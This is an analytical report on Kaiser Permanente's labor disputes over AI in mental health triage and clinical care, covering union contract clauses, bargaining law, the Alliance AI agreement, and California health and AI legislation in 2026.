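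It is hard to tell whether the clause has constrained Kaiser. The union presents it as a model for the north, but its fact sheet gives no example of a tool that Kaiser dropped or changed because of it. The scoring software that southern clerks use in triage predates the contract by years, so Kaiser would have to give notice only if it modified the software.

### If Kaiser automated a task

If Kaiser introduced an intake chatbot at a southern clinic where licensed clinicians still did triage, then laid off two of those clinicians, the union would have 30 days from learning of the layoffs to file a grievance. If meetings with managers didn't settle it, the union could go to an arbitrator, whose ruling would be final.

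The union would argue that Kaiser had used the chatbot to replace employees. Kaiser could answer that it used the chatbot to help patients get care faster, and that the clause records a shared intention and doesn't forbid layoffs. The contract bars arbitrators from adding to its terms, so an arbitrator who read it strictly could well side with Kaiser. The union would have a much better case if Kaiser hadn't given notice of the chatbot. An arbitrator might then order Kaiser to stop using it until the committee had reviewed it.

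The union's case would be even weaker if Kaiser moved the two clinicians to therapy instead of laying them off, because the clause mentions replacing employees but not taking over their tasks. Kaiser made a similar distinction when it told Becker's Hospital Review that "AI automates tasks, not jobs". The clause might not have helped Ilana Marcucci-Morris, who lost triage work but kept a job at Kaiser. It also wouldn't clearly apply if Kaiser waited for clinicians to quit and left their posts empty.

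The southern therapists also couldn't strike over the chatbot. Their contract rules out strikes, including sympathy strikes, while it is in force.

In Northern California, Kaiser offered to bargain if new AI technologies changed working conditions. Under that offer, the union could demand talks and propose retraining, severance pay or a trial period for the chatbot. If Kaiser refused to meet, the union could probably get an arbitrator or the NLRB to order it to. But once Kaiser had bargained in good faith, it could presumably go ahead with the technology. Spokesperson Candice Lee, in summarizing the offer, didn't say whether the talks would come before Kaiser started using the technology or only after working conditions had changed.

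The southern clause is therefore better for the union, mainly because it gives an arbitrator a basis for ruling on the outcome as well as the process. It still falls well short of job security. A stronger clause would bar Kaiser from laying off or reassigning clinicians, or leaving their posts unfilled, because software does part of their work.

### Bargaining over a decision and over its effects

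Kaiser's offer adds less to workers' protections if the law already requires most of it. Federal law makes private employers bargain with a union over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". An employer must bargain over the decision to make some changes. It may decide on others alone but must still bargain over their effects on workers, such as severance pay, transfers and the order of layoffs.

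The difference mainly affects timing. If Kaiser had to bargain over a decision to use a chatbot, the union could propose alternatives before Kaiser committed itself. A duty to bargain only over the effects would limit the union to negotiating what happened to the clinicians whose work the chatbot replaced. Kaiser would not have to agree to the union's proposals in either case.

In *Fibreboard Paper Products v. NLRB* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer should have bargained with the union before replacing its own maintenance workers with a contractor's employees to save money. The Court ruled this way partly because the new workers did the same work in the same plant and the company's basic business hadn't changed, and partly because a union can negotiate over labor costs.

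In a separate opinion, Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but warned against applying it too broadly. He wrote that a company should not have to bargain over decisions at the core of its control, such as investing in labor-saving machinery. Kaiser could cite that opinion in a dispute over a chatbot, though it isn't binding.

The Court took a narrower view of the duty to bargain in *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981). A cleaning company ended its contract with a Brooklyn nursing home after a dispute over its fee, and dismissed its 35 employees there. The Court held that the company did not have to bargain over ending the contract. It had to bargain only over the effects, "in a meaningful manner and at a meaningful time". The Court said bargaining over decisions like this should be required only if the benefit to labor relations outweighs the burden on the business. In a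 footnote, it left automation to be judged on the facts of each case.

The law is therefore unsettled on the question that matters most to the therapists. Sending their patients to outside therapists to save money looks much like *Fibreboard*, although Kaiser's outside providers don't work in its clinics. The NLRB has also generally treated moving work from union members to other employees of the same company as something to bargain over, which supports the union's complaint about clerks doing triage. A chatbot is closer to the machinery Stewart described. But if it took over conversations clinicians used to have, the union could argue that Kaiser had only found a cheaper way to provide the same service.

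Kaiser would almost certainly have to bargain over the effects of a chatbot anyway, so its offer would add something valuable only if it also covered the decision to use one.

A contract clause gives more protection than either kind of bargaining, because an employer can't change it before the contract expires without the union's consent. But a union can also give up its right to bargain in a contract, and Kaiser's other proposals might do that.

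### Layoffs, outside referrals and "sole discretion"

Under the expired northern contract, using outside therapists to meet appointment deadlines "will NOT result in the elimination" of Kaiser's own clinicians, according to NUHW. Kaiser wants to replace this with language that allows such layoffs and sets out severance terms. It also wants "sole discretion" to set or change its "operating and clinical models of care" for mental health.

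If Kaiser got that wording, it could argue that an intake chatbot was a change to the model of care, which Kaiser alone could decide. The union would cite Kaiser's promise to bargain over AI, and an arbitrator would have to decide which provision took priority. The therapists would be wise to have the contract specify this before they sign it.

The union says in its fact sheet that Kaiser is demanding sole discretion "for the first time". That may be true of Northern California, but Article 11 of the southern contract that NUHW signed in 2025 has the same sole-discretion wording. Article 11 also lets Kaiser refer patients outside when it judges that this would improve access or care. If these referrals eliminate jobs, the affected therapists get 60 days' notice and preference over outside applicants for other openings. Laid-off therapists can get three months' pay and benefits if they sign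 a separation agreement.

Kaiser seems to have valued these terms highly. In Courthouse News' *SoCal Kaiser mental health workers vote to end six-month strike* (2025), it highlighted the contract's "new model of care" and credited its network of more than 13,000 providers with a 10% increase in visits during the strike. It called this success "part of the future way we will deliver care".

The union wants the AI clause that Kaiser accepted in Southern California, but not the concessions its members made there. Kaiser appears to want those concessions without the clause. Adopting the southern terms would be an obvious compromise, but the northern therapists would lose their existing protection against layoffs from outsourcing, which is more specific than anything in the AI clause.

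Kaiser's main reason for these proposals is that demand for mental health care has grown faster than the supply of clinicians, so it needs both its own therapists and outside ones. That's a good reason to refer more patients outside, but a weaker one for being able to lay off therapists, since a company short of clinicians should want to keep those it has. Kaiser might still need fewer therapists in a particular clinic or specialty, but it hasn't argued this in its messages to staff.

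Kaiser also wants to drop the fixed ratio of new to returning patients. It says that the ratio dates from past problems with follow-up care, that it has since solved them, and that regulators now oversee this care. It says programs without ratios have had good results, but gives no figures. The union sees the ratio as a safeguard against new patients crowding out those already in treatment.

The last change concerns therapists' time outside appointments. Kaiser would keep this at 20% of their hours but no longer count training and department meetings when calculating it. If Kaiser applied the 20% to the remaining hours, a therapist with four hours of meetings in a 40-hour week would get 7.2 hours instead of 8. Kaiser says the reduction would be small in most cases. The proposal makes it easier to understand the union's fear that note-taking software will lead to fuller schedules.

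### Does refusing the clause show a plan to replace therapists?

The union reasons that if Kaiser had no intention of replacing therapists with AI, it would lose nothing by saying so in the contract.

Employers often refuse to give up options they have no plans to use. Kaiser's lawyers may worry that an arbitrator would apply a vague word like "replace" to any software that saves a clinician time. Kaiser would therefore be likely to refuse whether it plans to replace therapists or is merely being cautious.

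Ordinary caution is a less convincing explanation for Kaiser's refusal because Kaiser accepted nearly the same words in the southern contract in May 2025 and was refusing them in the north soon afterward. Kaiser may have decided that AI was improving too fast for such a promise. It may also have been more willing to sign in the south while trying to end a six-month strike, or it may be withholding the clause in the north to trade for control over outside referrals. Only the first explanation has much to do with AI, and even that could mean that Kaiser wants to keep the option open without having decided to use it.

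Kaiser's hiring and its record of no layoffs among these therapists also count against the inference. Kaiser adds that the union is basing its assumptions about layoffs on decades-old contract language. That may be true of general layoff provisions, but if the union has quoted the proposal to remove a specific protection against layoffs caused by outsourcing correctly, it is not true of that proposal.

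The published evidence suggests that Kaiser wants the freedom to use fewer of its own therapists. In the next few years, it would most likely do so by using outside providers. The layoff language concerns those providers and doesn't mention AI. The refusal isn't enough to support the union's claim that Kaiser plans to replace therapists with AI.

A narrower promise would be a better test of Kaiser's intentions. The union could ask Kaiser to agree not to lay off any therapist because of AI before the new contract expires, while expressly allowing note-taking software and other aids. Kaiser would then need to predict only a few years ahead, and the risk of an arbitrator misreading "replace" would mostly disappear. If Kaiser still refused, the union would have much better grounds for suspicion.

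## The agreement that gives other Kaiser unions a say over AI

In August 2025, while NUHW was seeking a promise that AI would not replace therapists, Kaiser and the much larger Alliance of Health Care Unions agreed to set up a joint task force on AI and to ask frontline staff where the technology might help. Kochan and colleagues, three employment researchers who sat in on the talks, give the fullest account. In their July 2026 report, they call the result a "landmark agreement".

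### The partnership and its job protections

The Alliance's members already had some protection against layoffs when the AI talks began. That protection dates from the labor-management partnership that Kaiser and the unions launched in 1997, after years of strikes and growing competition. The head of the federal mediation service had brought Kaiser's chief executive and union leaders together in late 1995. According to Truthout's *It's Down to the Wire in Tense Bargaining Talks at Health Care*, the unions had been preparing a joint campaign against Kaiser and offered it labor peace in return for a role in decisions.

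The Labor Management Partnership's *Employment and Income Security Agreement* (1999) commits Kaiser "to re-deploy, not lay-off, employees who are displaced". Kaiser must look for a job with similar duties, hours, shift and location. An employee who can't get their old type of job back moves to the closest one available and keeps their old rate of pay for at least a year.

The agreement covered about 60,000 workers and had no expiration date, according to the Los Angeles Times' *HMO to Provide Far-Reaching Job Protections*. The California Nurses Association, which had refused to join the partnership, called the agreement's safeguards weak. Jim Ryder, the union's Kaiser director, said Kaiser could move people to jobs more than an hour's commute from home. But he conceded that a year of security was more than the nurses' own contract gave them.

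The agreement protects workers, not the number of jobs, so Kaiser can still shrink a department by not replacing people who leave. It also has an exception for "extraordinary circumstances", and Kaiser's top leaders decide when those exist. One example listed is "technological changes which impact job classifications". In such a case, a joint review of what would be appropriate replaces the usual guarantees. If AI eliminated most of the work in a clerical occupation, Kaiser could plausibly invoke the exception. Kochan and colleagues credit the agreement with helping when Kaiser introduced electronic medical records, but they don't mention the exception.

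### Six meetings on AI

Kaiser and its partnership unions often use interest-based bargaining, in which each side explains what it needs before anyone proposes terms. The facilitators illustrated this with two people who want the same orange. They may cut it in half if they argue over who gets it, but if they explain why they want it, they may find that one needs the juice and the other only the peel.

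The AI group had 17 union representatives and 17 from management. It met six times between May and August 2025, for two or three days each time, and spent more than 150 hours on the subject. Members heard from a surgeon who had helped introduce robotic surgery, a psychologist who studies how AI affects people's sense of their work, and Kaiser's head of AI. One small group had a chatbot write a poem, which included the line "Will my worth be algorithmically declared?" Some members also used chatbots to summarize their discussions.

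The group said surprisingly little about job security. The researchers think this was partly because the 1999 agreement already dealt with layoffs, and partly because everyone wanted to seem realistic about AI. Union members pressed harder on whether AI would influence hiring, promotion and discipline, and on whether workers in redesigned jobs would still belong to a union.

They also asked repeatedly for a list of the AI tools Kaiser was using. Managers replied that compiling one might not be feasible. The researchers attribute this partly to Kaiser's regions and departments buying their own technology. If so, Kaiser may struggle to keep any promise to tell workers about new AI, even a sincere one, because its negotiators may not know about the tools.

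### The argument over "inception"

Union members and managers disagreed mainly about when workers should become involved. Union members wanted to take part from "inception", when someone first identifies a problem and considers how to solve it. Managers often agreed that early involvement was useful, but sometimes said it could realistically begin only once Kaiser had chosen a tool and was planning how to introduce it.

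If patients were waiting too long on the phone, for example, workers consulted at the start might explain that many callers are following up on unanswered messages, and suggest fixing that first. If Kaiser consulted them only after buying a chatbot to answer the calls, they could improve its wording or the training, but probably couldn't get Kaiser to reconsider whether it needed one.

Managers wanted to wait because buying technology can involve confidential information and takes specialized knowledge, and because they worried that busy union representatives would slow decisions down. One manager argued that a contractual right to take part "at inception" would lead to endless grievances, because ideas and pilot projects start all over the company and it's hard to say when each one began.

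That last objection is a good one, though a contract could avoid the problem by choosing a clearer moment, such as before Kaiser signs with a vendor. On the worry about speed, the union side described tools that Kaiser had bought before asking the people who would use them, and other cases in which Kaiser had asked for their views but not acted on them. The union side argued that these practices caused the delays managers wanted to avoid.

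The group considered giving union representatives seats on Kaiser's existing technology committees, but managers objected that those committees handle financial and confidential matters. It also rejected adding AI to the agenda of a joint cost-cutting task force, which was already busy.

The negotiators left the word "inception" out of the final text. Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025) makes employee input part of the technology "lifecycle", which "may include but is not limited to" identifying problems and designing solutions. The unions got the early stages into the text, but the word "may" means that Kaiser didn't promise to involve them in those stages every time.

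Kochan and colleagues write in their executive summary that employees' input will be incorporated "throughout" the lifecycle, starting with problem identification. This overstates how firm the promise is. They disclose that the AI model Claude drafted the summary and that they then edited it.

### What the agreement requires

The preamble makes three commitments, which the negotiators called relational care, employee voice and ethical use. The employee voice commitment is the passage about the technology lifecycle. Under relational care, AI is supposed to "complement clinical judgment and professional practice", and people should check its output and be able to step in where appropriate.

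That wording settled an argument about overriding AI. Managers had said the law already makes licensed clinicians responsible for their decisions. Union members replied that many of the workers they represent have no license but may have good reason to disagree with a computer. The phrase "professional practice" is meant to cover unlicensed workers, but neither they nor licensed clinicians get an explicit right to override the software.

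On ethical use, Kaiser and the Alliance commit to avoiding discrimination and bias and to being transparent and accountable. A drafting note in the copy that UNAC/UHCP published shows that the negotiators decided to move the words "hiring, performance evaluation and corrective action" from this passage to a list of topics the task force may discuss, which is much weaker than a commitment.

The same passage requires Kaiser to inform the union, "per local practice", of any new AI it will use to monitor productivity or performance, which is the most specific duty in the preamble. The passage sets no minimum notice period and doesn't require the union's consent. Any dispute goes through the local contract, so the protection may vary from one union to another. A rule like this would have covered the tool that rated nurses' tone of voice if those nurses had belonged to an Alliance union.

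The national task force has ten members, five from labor and five from management. It can share information about planned technology, discuss it and make recommendations, but it can't block or delay anything. It covers projects that affect at least two of Kaiser's regions, and it can agree to look at other large ones. It may also discuss any AI topic that worries either side.

Kochan and colleagues write that the task force will include leaders with direct authority over technology investments. The agreement records only an "intent" to include executives with experience in technology. Later in their report, the researchers urge Kaiser to appoint the people who make the investment decisions, which suggests that the membership was not yet settled. Membership matters because the task force can only make recommendations, which are worth more if someone with the power to act on them takes part.

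The unions kept their other rights. Discussion in the task force "does not supplant" local notice and bargaining, so a union that makes no progress there can still demand to bargain over how a tool affects its members.

The other half of the plan relies on Kaiser's unit-based teams, which number more than 3,500. In each team, workers and managers from the same department, often with a doctor or dentist, meet regularly to improve how they work. Kaiser and the unions agreed to train the teams in innovation and to record their ideas in a shared database so that other departments could copy the good ones.

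A team might notice that nurses enter the same information twice, and suggest software to fix it. But the agreement gives the team no power to refuse a tool that headquarters has bought. It also doesn't specify who would pass a team's ideas up to the national task force. The negotiators considered the partnership's regional councils for this, but found them too overloaded and too different from one another.

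### What the unions told their members

In summer 2025, UFCW Local 324 (2025), a Southern California union in the Alliance, told members that the task force would bring workers into the conversation early, which is a fair account of its aim. The union also said the Alliance was keeping them "at the center of every decision", but that overstates the role of the task force, which advises on multi-region projects.

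UFCW Local 400 (2026) went further while its members were considering the contract, describing a joint commitment to ensure that AI will "support—not replace—workers". The agreement contains no such sentence, and it uses the word "replace" only once, to say that the task force will not replace existing committees.

A member reading the flyer would probably expect to keep their current job. The union could reply that the preamble refers to the 1999 job-security agreement, but that agreement protects workers displaced by technology by promising to find them other work.

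### Weighing the researchers' verdict

Kochan and colleagues had unusual access, and usually at least two of them took notes at the same session. But when they praise the result, they are partly praising their own ideas. Before bargaining began, Thomas Kochan presented his team's framework for involving workers in AI to the Alliance's board, to a joint committee of Kaiser and Alliance leaders, and at a conference of about 380 people from both sides. He also suggested creating the AI group, and presented the framework again once that group was meeting.

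Kaiser and the Alliance could also review a draft of the report and suggest changes, though this didn't give them a veto. The researchers disclosed these conditions and list no funding from either party. Still, researchers who hope to keep studying an organization have a reason to soften their criticism of it.

A more important gap may be that the researchers attended the union side's private meetings but not management's, because Kaiser was "disinclined to approve this". They can therefore say much less about why Kaiser accepted the deal. The company may have come to value workers' advice, or it may have calculated that a committee with no power to block anything would barely constrain it.

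The researchers say in their report that the preamble sets no clear, enforceable guardrails, and that few of the managers in the talks made decisions about technology. Some managers told the researchers privately that they saw little value in the joint committees Kaiser already had.

The researchers' claim that traditional bargaining could not have produced this agreement is harder to accept. It may be true of the teams and the task force, which depend on cooperation. But the report cites the AI agreements that Hollywood's writers and actors won in 2023 after long strikes. The researchers acknowledge that the Kaiser agreement focuses less on protections for employees than other agreements do. Interest-based bargaining may be better at producing ways to cooperate than at limiting what the employer can do.

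They call the agreement the first comprehensive effort of its kind by a major healthcare employer. Even if that is true, it describes the agreement's ambition, and they published before there were results to measure.

### Strikes over pay, and a partnership in doubt

Despite the agreement on AI, the Alliance's unions struck for five days in October 2025, after their national contract expired on September 30. Wages were the central issue, according to *Kaiser Permanente Strike Activity Has Ended* (2025), a notice from LACERA, Los Angeles County's retirement association. UNAC/UHCP's four-week strike followed in 2026.

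In January 2026 Kaiser accused the unions of breaching a labor agreement by publishing a "haphazard and sensational" report about Kaiser (Brill, *Kaiser Says Unions' Actions Should Free It From Bargaining*, 2026). Kaiser Permanente (2026) says it decided that month to move the remaining issues from national to local talks, where it was making progress. The unions saw this as an attempt to divide them. In February, UFCW Local 324 warned that Kaiser's terms would let local contracts override the 1999 job-security agreement (*Kaiser Updates*, 2026).

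That seems not to have happened, at least for three unions in Oregon and Hawaii. Kaiser Permanente's *KP Proposal to ONFHP and HNHP* (2026), an unsigned draft from March, keeps the job-security agreement "in full force and effect". By mid-April members had ratified 52 contracts covering more than 61,000 workers, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026). They got raises of 21.5%, the figure Kaiser had first offered in October. The AI agreement became an addendum to each local contract.

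The AI addendum now depends on a partnership whose future is uncertain. Under the March draft, Kaiser and the unions would discuss how to "reconstitute" the partnership and finish by December 31, 2026, unless they agreed to continue. The terms governing unit-based teams would go into a separate document that initially runs to the same date. If the two sides couldn't agree on a new end date, that document would last as long as the underlying partnership agreement. The draft doesn't mention AI, but if the partnership weakened, the addendum would commit Kaiser to working through teams and councils that no longer functioned well.

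### The task force since ratification

Kaiser and the Alliance promised to set up the task force within 120 days of ratification. Counting from Kaiser's announcement on April 16, the deadline would be August 14 at the latest. When Kochan and colleagues published in July, they still described the launch as a future step.

The regional councils had an earlier deadline, April 1, to decide who would support the teams' work on innovation. UFCW Local 324 had returned to partnership activities only on March 30, and on April 24 it told members that the teams and councils were restarting. Its region probably missed the deadline, though a delay of a few weeks isn't surprising after two strikes.

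In late September, MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* reported that Kaiser was upgrading the database that tracks the teams' projects. As of early December, there were no public reports of who sat on the task force, whether it had met or what it had recommended. The task force may be working quietly, as internal committees usually do, but there is no evidence yet that it has changed how Kaiser chooses or uses any AI tool.

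### The other coalition's complaint

The Coalition of Kaiser Permanente Unions split from the Alliance's unions in 2018 and bargains separately. It has its own committee with Kaiser on AI and emerging technology. Yet the Coalition told The Markup that managers too often introduce AI without notice or workers' input. Its "see something, say something" campaign asks frontline workers to report AI they come across.

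The Coalition hasn't published a count of the tools its members have found, so it's hard to tell how often this happens. The complaint is plausible, though, because Kaiser's managers told the Alliance that even listing the company's AI tools might not be feasible. A department could buy software with AI in it without thinking to tell the union. The Coalition evidently still has to look for the tools itself despite having a committee, which is a warning for the Alliance.

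The Alliance's negotiators discussed whether to include Coalition leaders in the new task force but didn't decide. Many of the same tools will affect both groups' members, so leaving the Coalition out would make it easier to miss problems.

### A right to take part or a ban on replacement

Suppose Kaiser wanted software to handle most of the prescription refill requests that pharmacy technicians now process in two regions. If the technicians belonged to an Alliance union, its representatives on the task force could question the plan and recommend changes. They might persuade Kaiser to have a person check any request involving drugs that interact dangerously. Kaiser could also ignore them and install the software as planned. The 1999 agreement would then entitle technicians who lost their jobs to other work, unless Kaiser's leaders declared extraordinary circumstances.

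Under a firm ban on replacement, Kaiser could install the software but couldn't lay off the technicians because of it. An arbitrator could enforce the ban even if Kaiser had consulted no one. But the technicians might first see the software on the day it went live, with no say over whether it caught dangerous interactions. The ban could also fail to save the jobs if Kaiser blamed the layoffs on its budget or waited for technicians to quit. NUHW's clause in Southern California, which only records an intention, would be even easier to get around.

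The right to take part may be more useful for patient safety, because software can harm patients without eliminating anyone's job. It works only if workers hear about a tool in time and managers act on what they say. Kaiser says therapists gave input on the e-visit, but no question about suicide resulted.

A ban is clearly better for jobs, and the Alliance's deal doesn't show that workers can do without one. Its members could focus on having a say partly because they already had a promise about layoffs, though with a large exception. The AI committee Kaiser offered the Northern California therapists was similar to the Alliance's task force, but it came without the 1999 agreement because their union, NUHW, is outside the partnership.

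The 1999 agreement also weakens Kaiser's argument that it needs flexibility. For more than 25 years, Kaiser has promised to find other work for tens of thousands of employees if technology displaces them, and it digitized its medical records during that time. It could make the same promise to the therapists without having to predict what AI will be able to do. The union would be wise to ask for that promise without the exception for technological change.

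## What California law says, and the bills of 2026

Besides bargaining, NUHW has asked regulators to step in, arguing that California law already forbids much of what Kaiser does in mental health triage. Its complaints rest mainly on two sections of the state's Health and Safety Code. One governs who may decide how soon a patient needs care, and the other limits the use of software in deciding which care is necessary. In 2026 Kaiser's unions also backed new bills on AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed some and vetoed others.

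### Who may decide when a patient is seen

Section 1367.03 requires health plans to offer triage by telephone at all hours, and callers must not wait more than 30 minutes to speak to someone qualified. The section defines triage as assessing a member's symptoms to determine how urgently they need care, through communication with a doctor, registered nurse or other qualified health professional.

Unlicensed staff may ask a caller questions on behalf of a licensed colleague in order to refer the caller to licensed staff. But they may not "under any circumstances" use the answers to assess the caller or to "determine when an enrollee needs to be seen". For example, a receptionist may note that a caller has chest pain and transfer the call to a nurse, but may not decide that the caller can wait for a later appointment.

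When a caller to Kaiser's Northern California line reports thoughts of self-harm, the representative transfers them to a licensed clinician, which the law allows. A caller who answers no may get a routine appointment up to ten business days away, and the union says no clinician reviews that choice. If so, the caller's answers determine when they see a clinician, which is the legal problem.

Kaiser calls the clerks' role administrative. Its best legal argument is probably that the script makes the decision, not the clerk. But the law forbids unlicensed staff to "use the answers" for this purpose, which seems to cover a clerk who follows a script. Even if the script makes the decision, the caller hasn't communicated with a qualified professional. Kaiser would have a stronger case if the answers made no difference, for instance if clerks offered every caller the next free appointment.

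The union's case looks strongest on referrals to outside companies. Kaiser reserves these referrals for mild to moderate symptoms, and it's hard to see how a clerk could apply that limit without assessing the caller. None of this depends on AI, and NUHW doesn't cite the state's rule on algorithms in its July 2025 complaint.

The same reasoning applies in Southern California, where software scores the answers but an unlicensed person still collects them and books the appointment based on the score.

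### Whether an optional questionnaire counts as triage

Section 1367.03 fits the e-visit less well. Its prohibition applies to an "unlicensed staff person", and no staff member takes part in the e-visit. The definition of triage includes communication with a qualified professional, so Kaiser could also argue that a questionnaire with no professional involved isn't triage. The union argues that it's triage done illegally.

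California's definition of triage requires only "communication", so a clinician could presumably do it by video or secure message. In its complaint about the e-visit, the National Union of Healthcare Workers says triage means "to speak by telephone with" a professional, but those words come from the definition of waiting time. The triage definition would help Kaiser if a clinician read the e-visit answers before the referral appeared. In the union's test runs, however, the referral appeared within seconds.

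Kaiser also defends the e-visit as an additional path to care. The law requires plans to offer telephone triage and doesn't obviously forbid other options. If the telephone line met the legal standard, Kaiser could say that members who used the website had chosen not to call.

But a member who calls may be screened by a clerk, so Kaiser's defense of the e-visit depends partly on its telephone system being legal. Members also aren't making a very informed choice. Kaiser tells them that the questionnaire gives information "to your doctor", so they could reasonably assume a doctor will look at it before Kaiser recommends anything.

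The union also argues that, with the e-visit, Kaiser is practicing psychology, social work and counseling without a license, because state law treats assessment as part of those professions. For counselors, assessment includes "selecting, administering, scoring, and interpreting tests". Read literally, the definition could cover a receptionist who adds up the scores on a patient's questionnaire, so regulators will probably read it more narrowly.

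The other argument, based on section 1374.721, seems better. The union says the section requires plans to use specified criteria when they decide a patient's level of mental health care. One set of criteria, called LOCUS, includes risk of harm and ability to function, while the e-visit's questions cover only symptoms. If choosing between a self-care app, a 12-week program and a Kaiser therapist is a decision about level of care, Kaiser would need to explain why it can make that choice from 15 answers.

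### The rule on algorithms

Section 1367.01(k), which the legislature added through SB 1120 in 2024, applies to utilization review, in which a health plan decides whether care is medically necessary and so whether to cover it. In a typical case, a doctor asks the plan to approve a scan, and the plan agrees or refuses.

A plan may use software in this process, but the software must not "supplant health care provider decision-making" or harm the member, directly or indirectly. It also must not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed professional may decide what is medically necessary, after considering the patient's history and the requesting provider's recommendation.

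Kaiser's denial that it uses AI helps it much less here, because the rule covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", and adding up 15 answers and applying cutoffs is an algorithm. Kaiser says the e-visit doesn't use AI to determine medical necessity, but that doesn't rule out using an ordinary algorithm to do so.

Kaiser's better defense is that the e-visit doesn't do utilization review. Section 1367.01 applies to plans that review "requests by providers", and when a member fills in a form, no provider has requested anything. The e-visit also doesn't exactly refuse anything, since a member with mild symptoms sees an offer of Meru Health's program rather than a letter denying weekly therapy.

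The union replies that members can't get covered therapy without a referral from Kaiser, so software that issues referrals controls who gets it. The union can also cite subdivision (k)(4), which applies the rule to reviews of "requests for covered health care services" and doesn't mention providers.

The question is harder to settle because Kaiser is both insurer and clinic, so a single referral can determine what care a patient needs and whether the plan will cover it. Kaiser's reading fits the wording of the law somewhat better, especially the references to a requesting provider, but the union's fits the law's apparent purpose, which is to stop software from keeping patients from care they need. The union would have a much stronger case if it found a member who had asked for a Kaiser therapist and been turned down because of a score.

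The rule adds little to the case against the Northern California telephone system, where clerks follow a script. It is more relevant to the scoring software in Southern California, which is clearly a software tool, but the union would still have to show that booking an appointment is utilization review.

### The investigation

Robin Feldman, a professor at UC Law San Francisco who directs its Center for Innovation, agrees with the union about who must do triage. Feldman told Romeo that state law requires a licensed professional to decide what level of care a patient needs. In that comment, Feldman did not say whether the telephone script or the e-visit meets this requirement.

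Kaiser doesn't appear to dispute the rule. Its spokesperson Kathleen Chambers told Romeo that licensed clinicians make its "clinical assessments, triage and treatment decisions". The two sides disagree about whether booking a caller for next week, or showing a referral on a screen, is such a decision.

The DMHC will have to answer that question first. In late July 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating the e-visit complaint but said the details were confidential, according to the Piedmont Exedra. By then the complaint about Southern California's telephone system was more than 15 months old, and the Northern California one had been pending for a year. NUHW has asked the department to fine Kaiser, taking its earlier violations into account, and to order it to stop both practices.

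The wait is little indication of what the department is likely to decide, since about two years passed between the jump in complaints about Kaiser in 2021 and the $50 million fine in 2023.

### The bills that reached the governor

The legislature finished work on four relevant bills at the end of August, and Newsom decided on all of them on September 30, his last day to act.

| Bill | Author | Subject | Outcome |
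|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1979 | Mia Bonta | Clinicians' judgment when AI informs care | Signed |
| AB 2575 | Liz Ortega | Health care workers who override AI | Vetoed |
| SB 903 | Steve Padilla | AI in psychotherapy, including triage and recording | Vetoed |
| SB 947 | Jerry McNerney | Automated discipline and firing | Signed |

Labor leaders had pushed for nine AI bills that year and told Newsom, who was expected to run for president, that his decisions would affect their support. They won on seven, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). The losses were in health care. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, said unions still had work to do "to regulate AI in healthcare".

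### AB 1979 and clinicians' judgment

The California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979, and NUHW supported it. As the bill stood in April, it would have barred hospitals, clinics and medical offices from basing any clinical decision solely on the output of a clinical decision support system, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). It would also have required a licensed professional to use independent judgment when approving any decision based on such a system.

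The California Hospital Association urged legislators to vote against AB 1979. Writing for the association, Farouk (2026) argued in *AB 1979 (Bonta)* that AI saves lives when clinicians stay in charge, citing early cancer detection and alerts about deteriorating patients. Kaiser's own hospital alerts support the claim that AI saves lives, but they give little reason to oppose the bill, because two nurses and a doctor already review each alert before treatment changes. Kaiser could probably have kept the program as it was under the bill.

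By July, Bonta had softened the bill. According to the Medical Board of California's later analysis, facilities would now have to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability" to use independent judgment. The California Hospital Association's *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* (2026) records that the association changed its position from opposed to neutral.

The change would matter if, for example, a rushed doctor approved every recommendation without reading the chart. The hospital would have broken the law under the April wording, because nobody used independent judgment. Under the later wording, it could argue that the doctor was free to disagree, though that argument would be weaker if the hospital gave doctors so many cases that they couldn't realistically read the charts.

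The April version also contained a clause that could have changed Kaiser's telephone triage. It would have banned using AI to "direct, guide, or instruct" unlicensed staff in work that requires a license, according to the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). This wording closely matches Kaiser's description of its Southern California software, which prompts call center agents to book the appropriate provider. Kaiser denies that the software is AI, so even this clause might not have ended the dispute over it.

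In *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a Nonalgorithmic essay, Azra Bihorac writes that the signed law bars AI from independently performing work reserved for licensed professionals. Bihorac doesn't mention the clause about unlicensed staff. The law also extends the state's medical confidentiality rules to health care chatbots.

If Kaiser adopted an AI intake chatbot like Limbic's, the law could stop the chatbot from doing triage alone. It would do much less about the current e-visit if that only follows a fixed scoring procedure. A call center nurse who loses points for going against the software could argue under the law that Kaiser is failing to protect professional judgment, but would have no obvious remedy. AB 2575 would have let the nurse file a complaint.

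Newsom also signed SB 503, which requires developers and users of clinical decision tools to look for certain risks of bias and reduce them. Users must also keep monitoring the tools. The law could prompt Kaiser to check whether its hospital alerts work equally well for patients of different races.

### AB 2575 and the right to override

AB 2575 would have protected health care workers from punishment for disagreeing with AI. The final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) would have barred employers from retaliating against workers providing direct patient care "based solely on" their overriding, or relying on, a clinical decision support system. Workers could have complained to the state Labor Commissioner, who could have issued citations and ordered temporary relief.

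Of the four bills, this one best matched the advice nurses' complaints. Suppose the software recommends home care, a nurse sends the caller to an emergency room instead, and a manager lowers the nurse's score. Kaiser could have defended itself by showing another reason for the lower score, such as a breach of a written clinical procedure. But it couldn't have relied on a procedure that simply required nurses to follow the software.

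The bill defined a clinical decision support system as an AI system. If Kaiser's nurses follow advice from a fixed decision tree, the bill might therefore not have protected them for overriding it. It also would not have protected a nurse disciplined only for a long call.

The other half of the bill concerned lawsuits. Someone who contributes to an injury can sometimes escape liability by arguing that another person's later mistake was a superseding cause, meaning it broke the chain of events. AB 2575 would have stopped developers of clinical AI, and the organizations that choose or use it, from arguing that a worker's failure to override the system was a superseding cause.

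For example, if an AI system had recommended discharging a patient, a tired doctor had agreed, and the patient had collapsed at home, the hospital couldn't have argued that the doctor's failure to object removed the hospital's own responsibility. It could still have argued that the doctor shared the blame, or that the hospital had taken reasonable precautions. The rule would rarely have mattered for the e-visit, where there may be no clinician to blame.

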